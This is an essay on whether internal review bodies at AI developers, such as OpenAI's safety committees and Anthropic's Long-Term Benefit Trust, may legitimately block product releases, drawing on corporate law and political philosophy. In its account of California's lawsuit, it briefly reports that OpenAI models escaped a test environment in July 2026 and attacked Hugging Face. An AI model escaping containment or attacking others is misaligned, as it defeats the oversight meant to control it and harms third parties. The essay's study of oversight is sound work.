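# Whether internal review bodies at AI developers may legitimately overrule product decisions

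## What internal review bodies are and which decisions they can stop

An internal review body is a group that a company sets up, alone or with a partner, to examine releases and other decisions for safety or ethics. Several developers of large AI models have one. Its members hold no elected office, and its powers come from a charter, the document in which the company or its controlling body created it. Some review bodies only give advice. Others can issue a block, a binding decision to stop a release, delay it, or allow it only on conditions. Whether a body with that power may legitimately overrule the company's managers depends partly on the law and partly on what gives anyone the right to decide for others.

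An internal review body at an AI developer might read a new model's test results, conclude that the safeguards against misuse are too weak, and block the release even though the chief executive wants to ship it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a four-person Safety and Security Committee (SSC), chaired by the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, reported that the committee has the authority to halt the release of new systems that it finds unsafe. Kolter described this power more mildly, saying that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A request is much weaker than a halt, so it is worth checking which of the two any review body can issue.

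### Where a review body attaches to the chain of accountability

In an ordinary company, the officers decide whether to release a product. Directors appoint the chief executive and can dismiss her. Shareholders elect the directors and can sue them for some breaches of duty. Courts and regulators can fine the company, order it to stop, or make it compensate the people it harmed. The officers are "accountable management" in the sense that somebody has the power to hold them or the company responsible for each thing they do in its name.

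OpenAI has an extra layer, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation that controls the business. The business is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those affected. When OpenAI announced this structure in October 2025, O'Brien wrote that the nonprofit "technically" controls the PBC. The SSC is part of the nonprofit. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's, though he may observe all of the PBC board's meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions.

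The attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of their agreements with OpenAI over its new structure. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Attorney General Rob Bonta said that his office had secured concessions on safety.

A year later, the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced Bonta's suit alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit followed an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants injunctions,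 the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. No court has ruled on these claims. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation as well as the PBC, so the organisation that houses the SSC can be sued over safety, just as the business can. The complaint names no individuals from either organisation, including committee members, but it reserves places for 100 defendants to be named later.

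### Four types of body and four powers

What a review body can do depends largely on its place in the chain of command. Staff groups that advise rank lowest. One example is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which OpenAI (2025) described in an update on its voluntary commitments as a cross-functional body that evaluates risks and mitigations and makes recommendations to leadership. Its members know a great deal because they work in the company every day, but they also depend for their jobs on the people whose plans they assess.

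A committee of directors, such as the SSC, sits above management and draws on the board's authority. It depends less on the chief executive, but it usually knows less because most of its information comes from briefings that management prepares.

A board with outside members is more independent of the company. The closest example at an AI developer is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* reproduces the company's original description of the trust, which was to have five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, under terms meant to insulate them from any financial interest in Anthropic. Their main task was to elect directors, including a majority of the board within four years. The description did not include any power over particular decisions, though Anthropic later added some.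 Meta's Oversight Board also has outside members, but it rules on content, not model releases.

The last type is a joint body of two companies, such as the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which Microsoft and OpenAI set up to approve deployments of OpenAI's most capable models. A refusal can come from Microsoft employees, whose company has its own commercial interests.

The powers of these bodies also come in four grades. The weakest is to advise, which leaves the decision with management. The next is to ask for information. A committee that can demand test results or commission an outside review can make it much harder for management to proceed on a weak case. Setting conditions is a stronger power if the conditions are binding, because it can delay a release until a safeguard is improved. The strongest is to block a decision outright, without setting conditions under which it could go ahead.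 One body may hold several of these powers, and hold them over different decisions.

### The route through OpenAI

OpenAI wrote its first rules on internal safety review in December 2023, shortly after the brief removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to help leadership and the board prepare for safety decisions. A Preparedness team did the technical work and reported to the SAG. According to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Introduces New Governance Model for AI Safety Oversight*, which relayed a Bloomberg report, the SAG sent recommendations to Altman and the board, leadership decided on releases, and the board could withhold a model even if leadership had judged it safe. Every revision that OpenAI has published since has kept this basic division of powers.

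When OpenAI created the SSC in May 2024, the committee was hardly a check on Altman. He was one of its members, and its task was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). After a 90-day review, the committee recommended changes that included independent governance for itself, and OpenAI adopted them in its *Update on safety and security practices*. Altman left the committee that year. The Decoder listed the new members as Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, and reported that senior management would brief them on the safety evaluations of major releases. The committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns, but it held this power "along with the full board", so it is unclear whether the four could act alone.

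Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) gives the most detailed account of the procedure. It applies to risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model at the High threshold could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development too.

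A covered model moves through the procedure as follows.

1. Staff run automated tests for dangerous capabilities and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG reads it and finds that the model has crossed a threshold or has not, or asks for deeper study, for instance by outside experts.
2. If the model needs safeguards, staff write a Safeguards Report. This maps each way in which the harm could come about to the measures against it, with evidence of how well they work and an estimate of the risk that remains.
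3. The SAG then recommends deployment, requests further evaluation of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes better ones or a more restricted deployment.
4. Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the go or no-go decision and accepts whatever risk remains.
5. The SSC can review the decision and require reports from leadership. "Where necessary", the board may reverse the decision or mandate a different course.

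On paper, OpenAI's SAG has no power of any kind to block a decision. At the fourth step, leadership may decide without the SAG's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The SAG must keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can.

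The SAG may have more influence in practice than its formal role suggests. It approves the threat models, decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and determines whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it finds a Critical capability, the company's own guideline is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A chief executive who wanted to go ahead anyway would have to reject a documented finding, and employees may request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The SAG has no formal authority, but it has a fair amount of real authority if leadership takes its documented findings seriously.

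OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. It must first assess that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. A review body applying this framework therefore judges a release partly by what other companies have done.

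In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. The framework uses a much lower threshold for harm (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident), but refers back to the April 2025 procedure for deployment governance. It gives the directors of an Irish subsidiary oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes. Material changes to the framework go to them and to the SSC "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring their consent.

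OpenAI's review arrangements became less settled over the summer of 2026. In July, the company split up the Preparedness team and gave its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. In early August, it slowed its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities but did not say who had made that decision. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) then reported that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was on the way. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, a model needs a safety review to advance to each new stage. The SSC oversees these determinations, which "may be reviewed" with the SAG. That wording does not require SAG review, so it provides only a weak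 check.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Earlier versions of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, worked much as OpenAI's framework does, with capability thresholds, required safeguards for each, and a Responsible Scaling Officer to help carry the policy out. Version 3.0, of February 2026, relies more on published reasoning. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes the policy's central document, the Risk Report. In it, Anthropic assesses both the overall risk and the marginal risk, roughly the risk that its own models add to what would exist without them, and explains why it decided to continue development and deployment. The company can therefore declare that the industry as a whole is running an unacceptable risk and still go ahead.

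Marginal risk is also where Anthropic gives its review bodies the most power. According to GovAI, both the board of directors and the LTBT must approve a decision to proceed if it rests partly on a marginal-risk assessment. This makes sense because a company under commercial pressure will always find the argument that "others are doing it anyway" attractive, and it is hard to refute from inside the company. People with no financial stake are better placed to resist it. But their approval is not required if management concludes that the overall risk is acceptable without comparing it to the risk others already pose.

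The trustees' other powers under the policy concern information. In version 3.2, dated 29 April 2026, Anthropic authorised the LTBT to request an external review of Risk Reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, and formally required regular briefings for the trustees. These provisions cannot stop a release, but they mean the trustees need not rely on management's account alone when they vote on a marginal-risk case or choose a director.

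### Decision rights side by side

The table compares OpenAI and Anthropic only. "Override" means a decision by management, directors or owners that sets a block aside.

| Developer, document and date | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can block | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta), December 2023 | SAG, from the Preparedness team's reports | Leadership | Board of directors | Nobody in the company: the board has the final say |
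| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2, April 2025, with the agreements of October 2025 | SAG | Chief executive or a person he designates | The board, by reversing a decision; the SSC, as O'Brien reports its authority | The framework has no rule for overriding the board or the SSC; leadership may reject the SAG's advice |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy version 3.0, February 2026: decisions that rest partly on marginal risk | The company's staff, through the Risk Report | The company, with the approval of the board and the LTBT | The board or the LTBT, by withholding approval (GovAI) | Neither can give the other's approval |
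| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy version 3.2, April 2026: other decisions | The company's staff; external reviewers, if the LTBT requests them | The company | Directors, through their general authority over officers | Those who elect the directors, by replacing them |

The companies wrote all the rules described in these entries and can often rewrite them. How far the law prevents that depends on whether a rule is in a policy, a contract or a certificate of incorporation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that OpenAI's commitments could be "a really big deal" if board members take them seriously, or could remain words on paper.

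The early rules mostly concerned launches, but review can now reach more kinds of decisions. Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI already required safeguards against misaligned models before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability, and a halt to development at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A review body that judges such documents could stop a product months before a launch date is set. It would also be interfering with research, where managers have a stronger claim to know better.

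### Two senses of legitimacy

Normative legitimacy is the right to decide, whether or not people believe in it. A company's charter may give a committee the power to decide, and the charter may be legally valid, but someone could still ask why the committee's four members should determine what millions of others may use. An answer might appeal to the consent of those who wrote the charter, the committee's expertise, or the interests of people outside the company who would bear the harm and have no vote in its affairs. The same question applies to the chief executive, whom the public did not elect either. Evidence can help assess parts of an answer, such as whether the committee is more expert, but an opinion poll cannot establish the right itself.

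Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among those affected, that a body has the right to decide. Researchers can measure this belief, and it has consequences whether or not it is correct. Managers who accept a committee's authority will usually comply with a refusal they think is mistaken. Managers who see the committee as an intrusion can brief it late, describe a release as a minor update, or press the directors to abolish it. A committee can have one kind of legitimacy without the other, because staff and the public may trust a committee that has no good claim to its power or resent one that has an excellent claim.

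Managers answer for a bad decision, since directors can dismiss them and courts can hold the company liable. The objection to letting a review body block their decisions is that nobody can hold the body to account in the same way, so it is unclear what right it has to overrule them.

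## The moral argument over a body with no mandate beyond its charter

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. Power over a firm's products should lie with people who answer for how they use it.
2. Managers answer for their release decisions to directors, owners and the courts.
3. The members of a review body do not answer for their blocks in any comparable way.
4. A review body therefore has no right to block a release that accountable management wants to make.

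The conclusion is about normative legitimacy, so neither a valid charter nor the trust of the staff is enough to refute it. The argument depends on step 2 because, if managers did not answer for their decisions either, the principle in step 1 would count against them as much as against the review body, and nobody at the company would have the right to decide.

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 March. Outside testers find that the model can guide a person with no laboratory training through a hard step in growing a dangerous virus, and that the company's filters miss some requests for this help. A four-person review body blocks the release until the filters pass a test, and the engineers expect that to take three months. The chief executive thinks the risk is small. A competitor will release a similar model in April, and several hospitals are waiting to use the company's model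 for diagnosis.

### Friedman and Bainbridge on who should decide

*A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970) supplies the political half of the objection. The economist Milton Friedman argued that a corporate executive is an employee of the owners and must run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who gives up profit for a social aim is spending other people's money: the shareholders', the customers' if prices rise, or the workers' if wages fall. Friedman compared this to levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, which is a job for governments under the control of voters, legislatures and courts. An executive who does this becomes "in effect a public employe, a civil servant", and Friedman thought it intolerable that anyone should reach such a post without a political process.

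The four people in the imagined case fit this description well. Their block deprives the owners of three months of revenue and the hospitals of three months of use, to lower a risk to the general public, which did not choose them. They might argue that the danger is too urgent to leave to legislators. Friedman anticipated this argument and replied that people who make it have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and want to get the same result by undemocratic means.

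Friedman did allow two exceptions. An individual proprietor may spend his own money on social aims, and people may set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital or a school. The managers of such a corporation then serve that purpose instead of profit. OpenAI, as a PBC controlled by a nonprofit, may fall under the second exception. If its owners agreed to put safety ahead of revenue, a review body that blocks a product on safety grounds carries out their wishes, and Friedman's argument counts against a manager who ignores the block. An ordinary company that sold its shares on the promise of profit cannot use this defence.

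Stephen Bainbridge, a scholar of corporate law, worries more about whether a company can act than about democracy. In his essay for the *Micro-Symposium on Competing Theories of Corporate Governance*, which grew out of a 2014 conference, he argued that a large company cannot decide by consensus, because its shareholders want different things and know different amounts about the business. He said it works better when one body collects the information and makes the final decisions. Any power to review those decisions takes some authority away from that body. Bainbridge borrowed this point from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote that if B reviews every decision of A, there is only "a shift in the locus of authority from A to B". Bainbridge added that this holds even if B reviews only the major decisions. His view has not softened since. Delaware Litigation's *Accountability Not Corporate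 Law's Sole Value* (2025) quotes his complaint that scholars in his field respond to every problem with a "new, bigger, better accountability mechanism".

Arrow's remark is easier to accept than Bainbridge's addition. A review body that examines a handful of releases a year, for a few kinds of catastrophic harm, takes some authority from management but leaves it in charge of prices, hiring and most product decisions. Bainbridge was also defending the authority of directors, not chief executives, against interference by shareholders. When a committee of directors blocks a release, it is exercising the central authority he defends. His argument has more force when the block comes from an outside trust or a partner company that the directors cannot overrule. It also assumes that directors actually exercise their authority. Stewart (2009) pointed out in *Bainbridge's The New Corporate Governance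 (in Context)* that if boards are still "rubber stamps", Bainbridge's theory is little more than managerialism, or rule by executives.

### How far managers answer for a release

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane developed a useful account of what accountability requires for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They listed three elements: standards that someone must meet, information that lets others check whether he meets them, and the power of those others to penalize him if he does not. They warned that accountability to the wrong people can make an institution worse. The World Bank, they wrote, has traditionally been highly accountable to its largest donor countries, but this did not ensure that it considered the interests of the people living under its rules.

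Managers have a similar relationship with shareholders, and even that can be weak. In 1988 a Delaware court called the shareholder vote "the ideological underpinning upon which the legitimacy of directorial power rests", as quoted in the textbook *Governance and Accountability*. At Meta, which develops its own frontier AI models, Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, chairman and chief executive, has most of the votes. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten, according to the shareholder advocacy group Open MIC. For the annual meeting of May 2026, Meta (2026) reported 1,758,006,749 Class A and 342,307,492 Class B shares present or represented, which together carried 92.19% of all votes. CorpGov's *Meta AGM Results* puts Zuckerberg at 3,418,879,127 votes. That is about 61% of all votes in the company and 66% of the votes at the meeting, from about 16% of the shares there.

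Other shareholders have tried to change this. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* contains a resolution for one vote per share. In May 2026 a proposal about the dual-class structure won 26.5% of the vote. If Zuckerberg voted against it, as CorpGov assumes, more than three quarters of the other votes were in favour. In Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the board defends the structure on the grounds that it lets directors and managers focus on the long term, under robust independent oversight. Eleven of the twelve board nominees were independent by Meta's count, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to reject any of them.

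Zuckerberg still has to deal with regulators, courts and investors who can sell their shares. But directors who dismissed him would face an election in which he holds most of the votes, so the line of accountability in step 2, which should end with the owners, ends with him. He is not Friedman's proprietor either, because most of the money at stake belongs to other people. A review body that could block his releases would be a check on him if its charter kept him from abolishing it.

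Public benefit corporations have a different weakness. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Director Primacy Is Taken to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation*, the statutes governing them give directors "largely unreviewable" authority over a company's ends as well as its means. Because directors may balance profit against a public purpose as they see fit, it is hard to fault them for any particular balance.

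The people most at risk from the imagined release hold no shares and may never use the model. They can ask regulators to act, or sue afterwards if they can show what caused the harm. That may be enough for a small harm, but few companies could compensate the victims of severe harm as OpenAI defines it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of several kinds of AI governance, rates the laboratories' voluntary commitments as "failing" on legitimacy, because they lack democratic authorisation and there is no forum where laboratories must justify their safety decisions. The claim about the forum is slightly too strong, since California's suit against OpenAI may force the company to justify some of its decisions in court, though only after an attack on another company.

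Managers soon have to answer for a delay, because it lowers the next quarter's revenue, but they answer slowly or not at all for harm to people outside the company. They are therefore least accountable for the decisions that review bodies exist to check.

Review bodies may also be more accountable than step 3 allows. If directors can replace a committee's members, those members answer to someone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes answerability, the duty to explain a decision, from accountability, which also requires that the explanation can lead to a consequence, such as a correction or a sanction. It adds that real control includes accountability for failing to stop something when necessary. By that standard, a committee that approves a dangerous model should have as much to explain as one that blocks a safe one. Step 3 is true of a committee whose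 members nobody can question or remove, but a charter need not create such a committee.

### Delegated power and tied hands

Defenders of a block can say that the review body's authority comes from the directors, who had the power to stop the release and gave some of it to the body. (How much of that power the law lets them delegate is a separate question.) The chief executive took or kept her job knowing this, so she has what Buchanan and Keohane call a content-independent reason to comply, one that holds whatever she thinks of the particular decision. Their example is a club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules and so has a reason to follow even the ones she finds useless.

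The best rejoinder is that directors cannot delegate authority they never had. They have authority over the company's money and staff, but the dispute is over whether they have any right to decide how much risk strangers must bear or how long patients must wait. Each further delegation makes the problem worse. Buchanan and Keohane wrote of democratic states that the public's influence on officials can become "so attenuated as to be merely nominal", and a committee's link to the public is weaker still because no election connects them. Abiri (2026) makes a similar point about Meta's Oversight Board in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, arguing that its charter, published reasons and court-like procedure can legitimate how Meta exercises its power over speech but cannot explain why Meta should hold that power.

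This reply succeeds on behalf of the public, but it does not help the chief executive. The same directors gave her the authority to release the model and chose to limit it, so delegation favours the review body over her. If their authority does not cover risks to strangers, hers does not either.

A related reply is that a company may limit its own future choices. In a calm year, managers can foresee that they will be tempted to rate a risk too low when a competitor is about to launch and a great deal of money has already been spent, so they can set up a stop beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a stock exchange, which halts trading when prices reach a preset level so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. On this view, the block in March carries out a commitment the company had already made to itself.

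A company, though, probably has no single self to make promises to. Ulysses himself bore the discomfort of being tied to the mast, but a company's founders also bind later managers, investors and staff. Investors who bought shares after the charter was public have little to complain about, but the hospitals never agreed to anything. It also matters how much discretion the reviewers keep. If the charter had barred the release of any model whose filters miss more than one dangerous request in a thousand, the four members would only have to check a measurement. If it required them to stop "unsafe" releases, the judgement in March is theirs and not the founders'. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that rules move discretion to whoever defines and verifies the trigger rather than removing it.

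A company's commitment to bind itself may also be weak. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) observes that companies keep voluntary principles until they become inconvenient. Its example is OpenAI, whose chief executive had called advertising "a last resort" before the company announced personalised ads in January 2026. OpenAI is also free to relax its safeguards after a competitor's release, which is when the temptation to ship is greatest. The self-binding reply is therefore good when the trigger is specific and hard to change. A review body gains very little authority from a promise that management can rewrite in the week of the launch.

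### The claims of outsiders and the claims of better judges

Unlike these two replies, the all-affected principle appeals to the people who would suffer if the release went wrong. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, give a simple form of it, in which anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. The imagined release would expose millions of people to some risk of an epidemic. A review body with a duty to protect them would at least bring their interests into the decision.

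The political philosopher Robert Goodin examined how far the principle reaches in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). The affected people cannot be identified before the deciders are chosen, because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who decides. Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could mean nearly everyone in the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, accepts his reading as the only coherent one but concludes that it defeats the principle's original purpose of drawing boundaries around groups of decision makers. It adds that if people's right to take part rests on their interests, it is not obvious that everyone should have an equal say.

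A narrower principle would give a vote only to people bound by the rules. The potential victims of an epidemic would have no vote under it, because the company issues them no commands. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, found serious difficulties in this principle too. They suggested treating it as part of the all-affected principle, which must in any case supplement it.

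Even if outsiders affected by a release should have a say in it, the four members of the review body are not those outsiders, and no outsider chose them. The people affected also include patients who would gain from an early release. Asking affected people what they want is better than relying on a well-meaning committee to represent them. The all-affected principle is therefore a better argument against letting managers decide alone than for letting this committee overrule them. It still weakens the objection that the committee lacks a mandate, because outsiders did not choose the managers either, and the managers profit from the release.

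In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that authority is justified by the service it does to the people under it, which requires no election. On his account, a person has authority over someone who would better comply with the reasons that already apply to him by following that person's directives than by judging those reasons for himself. The directives should be based on those same reasons. They also replace his own weighing of them, so he may not treat a directive as one more reason to weigh.

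The chief executive in the example already has a very strong reason not to help anyone start an epidemic, and a good reason to help the hospitals. She is also thinking about her competitor. If she would get more of these decisions right by deferring to the committee, its block binds her. She cannot set it aside just because she reads the same evidence differently, since she has reason to defer precisely because her view is less reliable. One of Friedman's own arguments supports this. He doubted that an executive would know how to fight inflation, because nothing about his selection made him an expert on it, and the same is true of a chief executive and viruses.

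The usual objection is that expertise does not by itself give anyone authority over others. The philosopher David Estlund named the mistake of thinking it does the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a stranger who could manage your money better than you has no right to manage it. Raz could accept that example, because he allowed that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. That exception does not plausibly cover the decision to expose strangers to a deadly virus.

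A more practical difficulty is that the committee may not know better. On Raz's account, OpenAI's SAG may have a better claim to authority over a release than the SSC because the SAG's members are closer to the evidence, yet the SAG can only advise. The account also justifies authority one subject at a time. A committee of biologists might be entitled to block a release because of a virus risk but have no claim to block one because the model's political answers seem unfair.

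### Legitimacy without an electorate

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf faced a comparable problem with the European Union, which makes binding rules but gives voters little control over them through elections. He distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from the participation of the people who live under the decisions, above all through elections. Output legitimacy comes from solving problems that those people share. Vivien Schmidt (2013) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is effective, transparent, accountable and open to the people with an interest in it. She did not think a good process could make up for missing participation or poor results, although a bad one could undermine both input and output legitimacy.

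The imagined block has almost no input legitimacy, because the public did not elect the committee's members or approve its standard for filters. An SSC block would have slightly more, through OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general. The chief executive's decision to release would have no more input legitimacy than the imagined block.

The output is hard to judge from a single case. If the company fixes the filters and no epidemic follows, nobody will know whether the fix prevented one, while the hospitals' losses are easy to see. Output legitimacy would have to come from a record of many decisions, and most review bodies at AI developers are too new or disclose too little to have one.

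The committee can do most to improve throughput, meaning how it reaches its decisions. It could hear the chief executive and the hospitals before deciding, publish the test that the filters must pass, and set a date to review the block. If it only announced that the model was not ready, the block might be correct, but outsiders could not tell whether the committee had judged carefully or was just being timid.

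Buchanan and Keohane devised their three main criteria for institutions that make rules across borders without a world electorate. They thought it unrealistic to demand full democracy of such institutions, and too lax to accept them merely because states had signed a treaty. In a later lecture, Keohane adapted the criteria to places that lack both a strong government and a democratic public. This gives some precedent for extending them further, though a company under a working government is a less natural fit.

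- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the least controversial human rights.
- **Comparative benefit:** it must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get. A feasible alternative that would do significantly better, without excessive costs of transition, counts against it.
- **Institutional integrity:** its conduct must not depart grossly from its own procedures and stated goals.

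The imagined three-month delay is unlikely to violate anybody's basic rights, so it passes the moral test unless the company knows of patients who will die without the model. Comparative benefit depends on who else could have stopped the release. The committee would add little if a competent regulator had the same test results and the power to act, but a lot if the only alternative was the chief executive's own judgement. Judging the committee's integrity would require looking at its earlier decisions. If it had approved a model with the same fault a year earlier, when the company needed the money, its claim to obedience would be much weaker.

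Buchanan and Keohane held that an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these conditions it meets, and the more fully it meets them. They also required it to provide information, because outsiders usually cannot check the criteria for themselves. An institution must justify its more controversial decisions in public and let critics challenge both the decisions and the terms on which it is accountable. If it persistently withholds what outsiders need, they may presume it illegitimate. The committee could not safely publish which step in growing the virus the model explains, but it could publish its reasons and the test result, and let independent biologists see the rest.

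For a review body, these criteria are less demanding than full democracy but more demanding than a charter. They also explain why the chief executive can have reason to obey a block even while thinking it mistaken. Buchanan and Keohane deliberately set the standard for legitimacy below the standard for justice, because institutions could not coordinate anything if they lost all authority whenever someone disagreed with them.

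### Whether a power to stop needs less justification

A review body that can only block releases seems less threatening than one that could tell the company what to build, because it cannot spend the company's money on its own projects or order anyone to take a risk. A mistaken block can also be easier to undo than a mistaken release. The company can release the model later, but it cannot reverse some harms a release might cause, such as the spread of a virus. Rosenbacke and colleagues emphasize this difference, arguing that meaningful control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent or limit it beforehand.

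But delay harms people too. Suppose that the model would help the hospitals save five lives a day, and that releasing it with weak filters carries a one in a thousand chance of an epidemic that kills a million people, or 1,000 expected deaths. Blocking the release for 90 days would mean 450 deaths that the model could have helped prevent, so the block is justified if better filters remove the whole risk. If they remove only a third of it, the block prevents about 333 expected deaths, fewer than the 450 that result from the delay. These numbers are invented, but they show that a committee can't assume that blocking a release is the safer choice.

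Some people would still favour the block in the second case, because they think it worse to cause deaths than to fail to prevent them. This argument has some force, since the company would have helped to cause the epidemic, whereas it did not cause the patients' illnesses. But that is a reason for the company to be careful, whoever decides on its behalf, and it does not show that the committee should decide.

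A committee can also use the power to stop a release to direct the product, by blocking the release until management meets its conditions. It might ask first for better filters, then for a smaller model, then for a version without a feature that hospitals want. Stopping can also do more harm than directing, since withdrawing a model that hospitals already rely on may disrupt more lives than ordering a small change to it. A power to stop therefore needs less justification than a power to direct when the stop is short, reversible and tied to a condition the company can meet. An open-ended block with shifting conditions gives the committee much of the control that a power to direct would, so it needs a similar justification.

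### One unelected group in place of another

Even if the committee were wise, independent and open about its reasons, four people would still have settled a question that concerns everybody. Abiri makes this objection to Anthropic's "constitution", the 79-page document that describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have. He praises its seriousness but denies that seriousness can replace democratic authorisation. As evidence that public input would matter, he cites a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to contribute principles for a model. Their list overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half. The participants were choosing a model's values, not deciding when a model is safe to release, so we cannot infer from the experiment what the public would think of the March block. But it does give committees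 a reason not to assume that the public shares their view of acceptable risk.

Managers were already deciding public questions before review bodies existed. *On the Social Responsibilities of Business*, a reply to Friedman, points out that firms' policies on product safety and pollution directly affect the community. When the law lets a company decide whether to release a product, a manager who releases it imposes her own judgement of the risk on people who had no vote. Friedman's complaint about unelected civil servants therefore applies to her as much as to a review body.

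The committee cannot release anything on its own, so it does not simply take her place either. The company now releases the model only if two groups agree, and one of them may have nothing to gain from the launch. Requiring both approvals is an improvement if the groups have different incentives and separate information. The second approval adds less if the committee sees only what management shows it.

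A temporary block of three months can also give legislators and regulators some time to act before a model is released, provided they know about the block. After the release they can only react, especially if the company has published the weights, which others can copy and run. If the block is secret, the decision stays as private as it would have been without a committee.

Friedman's remedy was to choose people who do the work of government through a political process. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a partial version of this, in which private bodies authorised and overseen by government would certify AI developers. Such a body would have a public mandate that a company's charter cannot supply. Developers would join voluntarily, and in exchange they would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for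 harm) when customers misuse their models. Outsiders would gain a publicly authorised check on the company but lose one of the few ways they have of holding its managers to account.

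## Formal models of a second approval

If a release needs a review body's approval as well as management's, the company will ship fewer harmful models and hold back more safe ones. Economists have built simple mathematical models of this trade-off and of two related problems: relying on a subordinate who knows more but has different goals, and delegating a decision to someone stricter. They were writing about firms and central banks, so applying their models to AI releases is an extrapolation.

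### False approvals and false blocks

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising people who judge projects and sometimes reject good ones or accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one decision maker can approve a project, even if another has rejected it. A company whose management and review body must both approve a project is a hierarchy with two levels.

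Let h be the share of proposed releases that are seriously harmful, s the probability that a reviewer approves a safe release, and r the probability that a reviewer approves a harmful one. With one reviewer, a share hr of all proposals is harmful and approved, and a share (1 − h)(1 − s) is safe and blocked. If a release needs approval from two reviewers who judge independently, each with the same s and r, these shares become hr² and (1 − h)(1 − s²).

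In an invented case, 10% of proposals are harmful, and each reviewer independently approves 90% of safe releases and 30% of harmful ones. With one approver, 3.0% of proposals are harmful and released, and 9.0% are safe and blocked. With two, the figures are 0.9% and 17.1%. Per 100 proposals, the second approval prevents 2.1 harmful releases and blocks 8.1 more safe ones. It is therefore worthwhile only if a harmful release does more than about 3.9 times as much harm as blocking a safe one (8.1 divided by 2.1).

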